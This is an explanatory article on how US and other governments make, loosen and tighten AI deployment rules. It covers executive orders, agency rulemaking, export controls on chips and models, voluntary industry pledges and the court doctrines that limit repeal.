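# Can the executive weaken AI deployment rules, and what makes statutory safeguards last?

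## What kinds of rule govern AI deployment, and who can change each kind?

Governments control the release and use of artificial intelligence (AI) through several kinds of legal instrument, ranging from constitutional clauses to pledges that a company can drop at any time. A legislature passes statutes. The executive, meaning a president or a cabinet of ministers together with the agencies or commissions under them, applies those statutes and also makes many rules of its own. Some of these rules are safeguards, which limit or set conditions on the release or use of an AI system. Many newer safeguards concern frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available. Whether an executive can weaken a safeguard alone depends first on the kind of instrument that contains it.

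In most legal systems, a lower-ranking rule must stay within higher-ranking ones, so a president cannot cancel a statute by order, and an agency cannot write a regulation that no statute authorises. In these systems, whoever has the power to make a rule can also usually revoke it by the same steps.

### From constitutions to pledges

Constitutions are the hardest rules to change, and an executive can rarely change one alone. In the United States, an amendment usually needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and the president has no formal role. Constitutional proposals seldom address AI, but Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis has proposed a clause under which AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The revision needs votes in two successive parliaments, according to the Associated Press article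 *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026). At the first ballot, in July 2026, the opposition refused its consent and most of the government's proposals drew between 158 and 161 votes, according to News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026). That was short of the 180 cited in Ta Nea's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). A proposal that wins only a bare majority in the first parliament needs 180 of the 300 votes in the next, so a prime minister with a working majority may have to wait for an election and then find allies, which can take years.

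Statutes rank below the constitution. In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill, a committee studies and often rewrites it, and both chambers must then pass the same text. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber. Repeal requires the same process, so a law that was hard to pass is also hard to repeal. States have their own versions of this process, which California's legislature used to pass SB 53, a law requiring frontier developers to write safety protocols.

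Congress moves slowly even on popular bills. The DEFIANCE Act of 2025, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by June, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Senators introduced a bill on permits and electricity costs for data centres in September 2026 and voted 73 to 25 in November to advance it, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that amendments and a final Senate vote were still to come. Presidential backing does not guarantee passage either. The White House had supported several bills to displace state AI laws, but none had by then got through Congress, according to Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), an analysis for the research group LawAI.

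Legislatures do not settle every detail themselves. They delegate some of the work to agencies, whose regulations then have the force of law. A US agency normally changes a regulation through notice and comment: it publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public and gives reasons for the final rule. That commonly takes a year or more, and a court can strike down the result. Some rules move much faster. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule, a type that generally takes effect before the agency has worked through any comments. Its target, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, was a loophole through which Chinese AI developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. (European usage is confusing here. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is a law that the European Parliament and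 the Council of member states adopt together, so it belongs with the statutes.)

The president alone can issue an executive order. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes it as a written directive to executive branch officials, which carries a number, cites the president's authority and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It is not a statute, and Bullock says a president generally cannot use one to displace state law, only to announce goals and tell officials to pursue them. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, President Donald Trump told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their AI models to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August. An order may take weeks or months to draft, but a president can revoke it with a single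 signature, as Trump did on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, his predecessor's main order on AI.

Ministers, agency heads and budget offices issue internal directives and guidance. They need only follow their department's own procedures to change them, which a determined head of department can do in days. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He didn't need to amend a statute because, as FedScoop noted, Congress had never formally authorised the institute. Presidents sometimes write this flexibility into an order. Trump's order creating America.gov, an AI-based portal for public services, lets the White House budget office add or remove services by memorandum.

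A US federal agency can often change a contract's terms in weeks or months. Although a contract needs the consent of both sides, which should make it harder to change than a memorandum, federal contracts usually let the government order changes within the contract's scope or end the contract for its own convenience. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, agencies have written AI requirements into contracts, and many use the statutory definition of AI.

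The last kind of rule is the voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge of internal controls, independent audits and board oversight for frontier models. The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties, according to the National Law Review. A signatory can drop its commitments at any time, and the government can stop asking for them.

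The order of this list is approximate. An agency may issue an interim regulation faster than it can renegotiate a contract, and an old directive that nobody wants to revise can outlast several statutes. A rule high on the list is also not necessarily strict. The Greek clause would require nothing specific of any developer, but a contract can forbid a named use outright.

### Executive amendment and its three forms

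An executive amendment is a change to a rule's content that a president, minister, agency or commission makes without a new act of the legislature. It can loosen a rule or, like the Commerce Department's interim rule on rented chips, tighten it. The executive can amend a rule in three ways.

The most obvious way for the executive to weaken a rule is to change its text. It can do this wherever it wrote the text itself, which includes orders, directives, guidance and regulations, though changing a regulation requires following the rulemaking procedure. Such changes are comparatively easy to see because there is an old version and a new one, and the government has to publish the new version of an order or regulation.

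The executive can also change or waive a rule by using a power that the legislature wrote into the statute. What the statute permits can then change a great deal while its wording stays the same. Under US export controls, for example, sellers need a licence for restricted chips, and the Commerce Department decides whether to grant it. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, though none had shipped as of that month. Congress passed no new law for any of this, since it had already left the decision to the executive.

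Finally, officials can stop a rule from having effect without changing its text. They may decline to enforce a law, deny resources to the agency that applies it, or make it expensive for someone else to keep it in force. This is not strictly an amendment, but it leaves the people the rule was meant to restrain or protect in much the same position as if someone had rewritten it.

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws may be an example. He directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it finds "onerous" and to withhold certain broadband grants from the states that have them, as far as federal law allows. Congress created the grant programme in 2021 with $42.45 billion, and estimates put the portion at stake above $21 billion. The plan doesn't change the text of any state's law. Bullock nonetheless judged that the funding section had more potential to affect state AI legislation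 than any other part of the order, mainly in small rural states that need the money; California and New York can afford to go without it. This is a borderline case, though, because a state legislature that repeals its law under this pressure has still voted to do so.

### A worked example: Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which renamed artificial intelligence across the executive branch. The order is a useful example because its drafters had to mark, clause by clause, where the president's own power ended. The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

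In section 2, Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and "other non-statutory documents". The executive controls the wording of these documents, so the president could change it at once. Still, he applied the change only going forward, so agencies need not alter existing regulations, contracts, grants or presidential actions.

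Section 3 of the order defines "super intelligence" as exactly what Congress already calls artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. A system therefore doesn't have to exceed human intelligence to count as "super intelligence", and an ordinary spam filter probably qualifies.

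The president could only start the process of changing the statutory definition. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send him draft legislation. The draft had to come with an assessment of whether the new term should modify, expand or supersede the existing definition, and a list of the other statutes that would need matching edits. The order expressly leaves room for a later act of Congress to replace the order's definition.

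The agencies' responses fit that division of powers fairly well. The Food and Drug Administration began using the new terms in its public communications on 16 November and said that companies submitting information to it had no new obligations, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, said it was updating its own communications. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expected the near-term effects to be procedural and administrative.

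On 28 November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets and company disclosures, would soon make the term mandatory, without saying for whom. That would be a different kind of act, because it would bind private companies and require a power granted by Congress. The SEC may have that power. According to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), one of the SEC's statutes allows it to define terms and to tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. Staff could also issue guidance and question companies that kept the old word in their filings. But a binding requirement would probably need a full rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. By 30 November the SEC had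 announced no formal change.

The deadline for the draft legislation fell on the same day as Trump's announcement, as IBTimes UK noted in *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. No proposal had appeared in public by early December 2026, though one may well exist, since the order requires Kratsios to deliver it to the president, not to Congress or the public. Either way, it has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. Bullock pointed this out when the December 2025 order also called for draft legislation, and added that by far the most likely outcome was that Congress would not enact it. The odds have hardly improved. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but even they will have only 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need.

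Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret AI laws, treats a definition as a choice that can affect a law's scope, its enforcement and the authority of the institutions that apply it. Agencies have used the definition of AI in section 9401(3) in contract requirements, reporting duties, grant programmes and guidance. If Congress rewrote it, a narrower version could remove systems from many of those rules at once, and a broader one could bring new systems under them.

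The borrowed definitions are easier to change than the original. Only Congress can change the wording in the US Code, but an agency that chose on its own to cite that wording in its guidance can delete the citation or write a different definition without asking Congress.

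## How long do AI rules last when the executive makes them alone?

Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main order on AI, lasted 448 days. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress did not vote on either step. Some of the work that agencies had done under the order ended at once, but the White House budget office rewrote another part, and a testing unit continued under a new name.

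### What Executive Order 14110 left behind

The strictest part of the order applied to private companies. In section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious security risks. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs) and the results of their safety tests. Until Commerce defined the category more precisely, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

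A president needs a statute to impose duties like these. Biden used the Defense Production Act for the reports. He based planned rules for cloud providers with foreign customers on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide control over foreign transactions in a declared emergency. Both statutes remained in force after Trump cancelled Biden's instruction to use them this way, so a later president could give a similar instruction.

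The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order in one line, item (ggg) in a list of 78 revocations. Because Biden had used emergency powers, Trump also reported the revocation to Congress, eight weeks after it took effect. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reproduces his letter of 17 March 2025.

The reporting duty ended immediately because only the order required it. Commerce had proposed regulations on company reports and cloud providers in 2024, but it had finished neither when Trump took office. A finished regulation would have stayed in force until the department repealed it.

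Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where they couldn't finish at once, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed, weakening those rules while they worked on changing the text.

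Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, 60 days to revise two memoranda on AI. M-24-10 covered how federal agencies use AI and M-24-18 covered how they buy it, according to Akin's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The office issued replacements in early April 2025, slightly late.

The office's 2024 rules required agencies to tell people about their use of AI, let them opt out, and provide human review and a way to appeal. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) found that the 2025 replacement kept appeals, human oversight and inventories of the AI systems that agencies use, but dropped notice and the opt-out. People could still appeal a decision but might never learn that AI had played a part in it.

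Statutes explain some of this pattern. Congress had told the budget office in 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so the office could not go without any, and a 2022 law required the inventories. Trump had also ordered inventories in December 2020, which probably helped them survive. No statute required notice or an opt-out in these terms. But none clearly required the appeals process either, and the new administration kept it, so an executive rule can survive simply because the next president does not object to it.

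The AI Safety Institute most likely survived for the same reason. The Commerce Department had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models, and Biden's order never named it, so revoking the order didn't close it. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission closer to the new administration's interest in security and competitiveness. It kept testing models under voluntary agreements. NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026).

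CAISI has no more legal protection than it had under its old name. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews. The unit still existed, but the public could no longer see its findings.

### Is 448 days unusual?

Executive orders can last for decades, but some are short-lived. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower studied US orders issued between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long something lasts when some cases have not yet ended. Many old orders are still in force, and leaving them out would make the typical order look shorter-lived than it is. Thrower found that an order's lifespan depends on politics both when a president signs it and afterwards. An order is more likely to be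 revoked when the president in office disagrees with the one who signed it.

In January 2025, Trump's first list of revocations covered 67 of Biden's executive orders and 11 of his memoranda. Judging by the numbering of the orders, Biden had signed 162, so Trump revoked about two in five of them in a single day. Of the 78 items, 45 dated from 2021 and had lasted between three and four years, while 17 were less than three weeks old. At least three were orders that Biden had used to revoke earlier presidential actions.

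These figures come from one handover between rival parties, so they are a poor guide to the average order. Presidents also issue orders on routine matters such as pay scales, and a successor has little reason to revoke those. An order on a disputed subject is more likely to be revoked, and AI had become a disputed subject by 2024, when Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order.

Orders left off the first list of rescissions could still be rescinded later. Trump issued another set of rescissions in March 2025, in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). Biden's order 14141, also on AI, was issued in his last week in office and lasted about six months, until 23 July 2025, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*.

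### In 2026 the same president tightened

In 2025 Trump mostly loosened federal AI policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's policies, a plan to find and remove "onerous" regulations, and an order against state AI laws. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and parts of the administration wanted to examine such models before release.

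Officials drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

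Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The change took twelve days and required no hearing or published reasons.

Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which systems count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a model's ability in cyber operations, which agencies measure with classified benchmarks. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners that receive the model next. Because the order contains no numerical threshold, the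 NSA can cover more or fewer models by changing a classified one, without the president's signature.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order a "rehash" of earlier proposals, including Biden's, and complained that the administration was redoing what it had dismantled. The order does partly resemble Biden's approach, but Biden required companies to report information, while Trump invited them to hand over the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift in focus from AI safety, such as whether systems act on human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

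Both the May draft and the signed order included a clause against licensing. Section 3(c) of the final text reads, in part, "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but it doesn't forbid them to restrict a model under another law. A company also couldn't easily enforce the clause, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable right against the government. A president could remove the clause with another order.

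### Is the voluntary framework a licence?

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used another law to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down entirely. Fable returned to the public some weeks later, with stricter guardrails, after private talks with the White House.

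OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6, initially to a small group of partners. It said on 26 June that it was doing so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that Congress never authorised. It says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It warns that a president could favour a company in which he had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but secrecy would make them hard to detect. The paper concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration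 might have done the same.

Londoño (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, reached much the same view in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, though he started from the opposite position. He dislikes pre-approval of any kind and thinks a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would be a mistake, but he judged the informal system worse in some respects. A formal regulator has to give technical reasons and allow appeals within limits set by Congress, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private over unpublished standards.

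The administration answers that participation is voluntary. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official used that word in August when confirming that the framework was complete, and section 3(c) supports that description as a matter of legal form. But Trump's order doesn't address what happens to a company that declines. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out this gap within two days of the signing.

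The events of June support only part of the charge. The executive clearly can keep a finished model off the market, and it did so without a published standard. It is less clear that the executive punishes companies for refusing to take part. The framework did not yet exist in June, and Anthropic said it had already let officials test the model and been assured it was safe. Londoño reports this himself, although he concludes that companies that avoid the tests will probably face retaliation. On his account, the more immediate problem is that cooperating did not protect Anthropic. OpenAI may well have complied because of what had just happened to Anthropic, but that is an inference about motive.

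Even after the framework was ready, the White House planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials could therefore tighten or relax the framework without outsiders knowing.

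Trump needed no new statute to move from a hands-off policy to holding back individual models. But a president still has slightly less freedom to tighten rules than to loosen them. He can cancel a predecessor's order for any reason, but he needs some authority from Congress to restrain a private company. Courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute, according to the legal forum Just Security. In June, the administration could cite export-control law as its authority, and it didn't need any for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI agreed.

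Critics on both sides want Congress to settle the matter, but they disagree on how. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño wants a narrower regime that covers only significant risks and leaves more room for industry. In May, before any of the restrictions, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that a government without a settled process would improvise once a serious threat appeared, and would probably overreach.

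### From review to self-policing

By the autumn Trump was stressing restraint again. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, companies check their own controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called the accord "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

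Trump called the accord "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Biden had begun with voluntary commitments from AI companies, in July and September 2023, and then issued Executive Order 14110. Trump nearly reversed this sequence. The June framework came first, and the accord did not replace it. By October, companies therefore had a public pledge that carried no penalties and an unpublished review process whose penalties were uncertain.

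### Canada's directive

Canada has relied on executive rules for longer. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Departments must assess each system's likely impact and meet stricter requirements for notice, explanation, expert review and human involvement when the impact is higher. Ministers can change the directive without Parliament's approval, and in 2023 they extended it to decisions about the government's own staff.

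The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have gone further than the directive by putting duties on private companies with high-impact systems. It lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before a final vote. The directive stayed in force because it had never depended on the bill, but it binds departments, not private developers.

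Canada's directive is legally about as easy to weaken as the American budget office's memoranda, yet Canada kept its notice requirement while the budget office dropped its own. Thrower's findings on US orders suggest this may be because the same party governed Canada throughout the directive's first six years. The Liberal Party was in office when ministers issued the directive and won again in 2025.

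## How hard is it for a US agency to repeal a regulation?

Canadian ministers and the White House budget office can rewrite their own directives with little procedure, but a US agency has to follow more steps to weaken a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general law on how federal agencies act, defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing a rule, so an agency normally has to take the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one. But the rules that matter most for frontier AI are largely exempt from those steps, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department used a press release to stop enforcing one of them.

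### The ordinary procedure

To repeal a regulation, an agency first drafts a proposed rule. If the change is significant, the White House's regulatory review office reviews both the proposal and the final rule before they are published. For notice and comment, the published proposal must cite the agency's legal authority, and the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency must then give its reasons for the final rule and respond to the significant comments.

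A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The APA makes an exception for a rule that "relieves a restriction", so an agency can often loosen a rule sooner than it could tighten it.

People harmed by the repeal can sue. The judge checks whether the agency followed the required procedure, stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons. A judge who finds a serious fault will usually set the repeal aside, which restores the old rule. Much of this review concerns procedure because agencies generally know their subject better than judges do (Caputo 2025, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*). A judge may not know where to set a computing threshold, but can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.

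An agency that loses in court can try the repeal again with a better explanation. Losing mostly delays the repeal, which matters to a president with a four-year term.

### What four Supreme Court cases add

In 1981 the Reagan administration rescinded a rule that would have made carmakers install airbags or automatic seat belts. The government argued that courts should review a rescission as lightly as a refusal to regulate. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court disagreed and applied the same test it would apply to a new rule. The agency had concluded that carmakers would choose automatic belts that people could detach. The Court held that, even if this was true, the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that finds part of a rule ineffective must therefore consider obvious alternatives before repealing the whole rule.

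*FCC v. Fox* (2009) is more favorable to agencies that change policy. After years of allowing isolated swear words on television, the Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single one as indecent. The Court said that an agency does not have to show that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must acknowledge the change, stay within the statute and have good reasons. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

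The Court applied the point about reliance in *DHS v. Regents* (2020). The Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to people brought to the country as children. The Court agreed that the department could end DACA, but held that it had failed to consider whether to keep the protection from deportation without the other benefits, or how people had built their lives around the programme. The Court also refused to rely on reasons that a later secretary gave nine months after the decision to end DACA. DACA began as a memorandum, so the duty to give reasons can apply to some policies that never went through notice and comment.

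For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which let successive administrations switch between readings. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that deference, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still give an agency's view some weight, depending partly on whether the agency has held it consistently (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). An interpretation that changes with each president would therefore get less weight.

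*Loper Bright* makes it harder for an agency to justify a repeal by claiming that the statute never allowed the rule. It also exposes the original rule to the same scrutiny. It makes little difference where Congress plainly left the choice to the executive, since the best reading of such a statute is that the executive may choose.

Mark and Scher also expect the "major questions" doctrine to make strict AI rules harder to create. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, and they have no doubt that a system of government approval for AI models would qualify. A repeal is much less likely to raise this problem, so the doctrine does little to keep a strict rule in place.

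### Ways around the steps

The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must explain why it found good cause, and courts have mostly confined the exception to emergencies and minor corrections.

Trump tried to stretch the good cause exception in a memorandum of 9 April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*. He told agencies to look for regulations that conflicted with ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to repeal the unlawful ones without notice and comment where good cause applied. He argued that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal anyway, and that keeping an unlawful rule is against the public interest. This argument works if a court has already struck down the rule or one just like it. It is much weaker if only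 the agency seeking repeal says the rule is unlawful. *Loper Bright* changed how judges read statutes but did not by itself invalidate any AI rule.

An agency may also postpone a rule's effective date without changing its text. Courts have been wary of such delays. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt* (2017), a federal appeals court treated a delay to methane limits as equivalent to amending or revoking them, so the agency needed legal authority for the delay. Export-control officials have more freedom to delay rules. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a final rule suspending an interim rule for a year, without asking for comments first. The interim rule had extended restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies.

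Congress also has a shortcut for canceling new rules, the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send each new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. Congress then has a limited period, nominally 60 days, to cancel the rule by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. After that, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form", as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, unless a later statute allows it.

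The Congressional Review Act lets a president with narrow majorities in both chambers remove a predecessor's rule without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. Congress has to act, so this isn't an executive amendment. The review period restarts for rules issued late in the previous Congress, so rules finished in an administration's last months are the most exposed. Congress used the act once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017 and 2018.

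### Why the security exemption matters most for frontier AI

The APA's rulemaking procedure does not apply to a rule "to the extent" that it involves a military or foreign affairs function. Courts don't apply this exception to every rule with an international connection, and some have asked whether a public comment period would have clearly harmful consequences abroad.

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers advanced chips and can cover models, Congress went further and exempted the Act's functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. *State Farm*, *Fox* and *Regents* all apply those review provisions, so a challenger to an export rule has far fewer grounds, mainly that the agency violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

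Regulations under the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports from companies, are exempt from the APA's rulemaking sections, but the U.S. Code still requires at least 30 days for public comment. The agency must also consider the comments and publish written responses with the final regulation, according to FindLaw's *Public participation in rulemaking*. In urgent circumstances, the agency can issue a temporary rule without a comment period, but it must hold one before making the rule final.

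Because there is no federal statute written for frontier models, officials have relied on laws like these whenever they wanted to bind developers or chip sellers. The foreign affairs exemption is therefore close to the normal case in frontier AI, though it may look like a technical exception in a general account of US regulation.

Commerce has used this freedom both to tighten and to loosen export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the December 2025 decision on Nvidia's H200 chips into law, and it took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published in the Federal Register. Officials had previously presumed that they would deny licences for such exports to China, but under the new rule they would review applications case by case. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that the US had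 enough supply and that an independent laboratory in the US had tested the chips.

Ten months later the bureau tightened its rules on rented computing power, again with immediate effect. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. But the exemption from procedure doesn't give the bureau the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Congress never enacted the bill. A court that reached the question could well ask why the bureau supported a bill to grant a power it now says it already had.

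### The AI diffusion rule

The bureau published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Close allies could buy the chips without limit, much of the world faced caps, and countries of concern could not buy them at all. The bureau issued it as an interim final rule, so it took legal effect immediately, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

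Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it was dropping the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The web version used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF used "initiated". The difference mattered because Commerce had not taken any of the steps to remove the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun a rulemaking and told the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO's lawyers considered the two parts of the announcement separately in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). They accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the blanket refusal to enforce was, because it lifted licensing and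 reporting duties from every company at once without any further step. They distinguished it from a student-loan policy under which the Education Department postponed penalties but borrowers still owed their payments. Commerce had itself written that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

The finding had little practical force. The GAO cannot make Commerce comply, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing failures to do what it requires. Congress could have voted to disapprove the non-enforcement policy, but Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

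The unenforced rule still mattered somewhat to companies. In May 2026 Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because it remained in force and the government has five years to bring an export-control case. A future administration might have had trouble punishing companies that had relied on an official press release, but it could have resumed enforcement without writing a new rule.

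The replacement was slow to arrive. It was on the bureau's agenda by September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) reports that Commerce sent a draft to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Officials had considered asking foreign countries to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees in return for 200,000 chips or more.

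Commerce formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 through an interim rule on rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the parts removed. Commerce kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over certain foreign-made chips. It will take comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the change took effect. The new rule describes the old one as having "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

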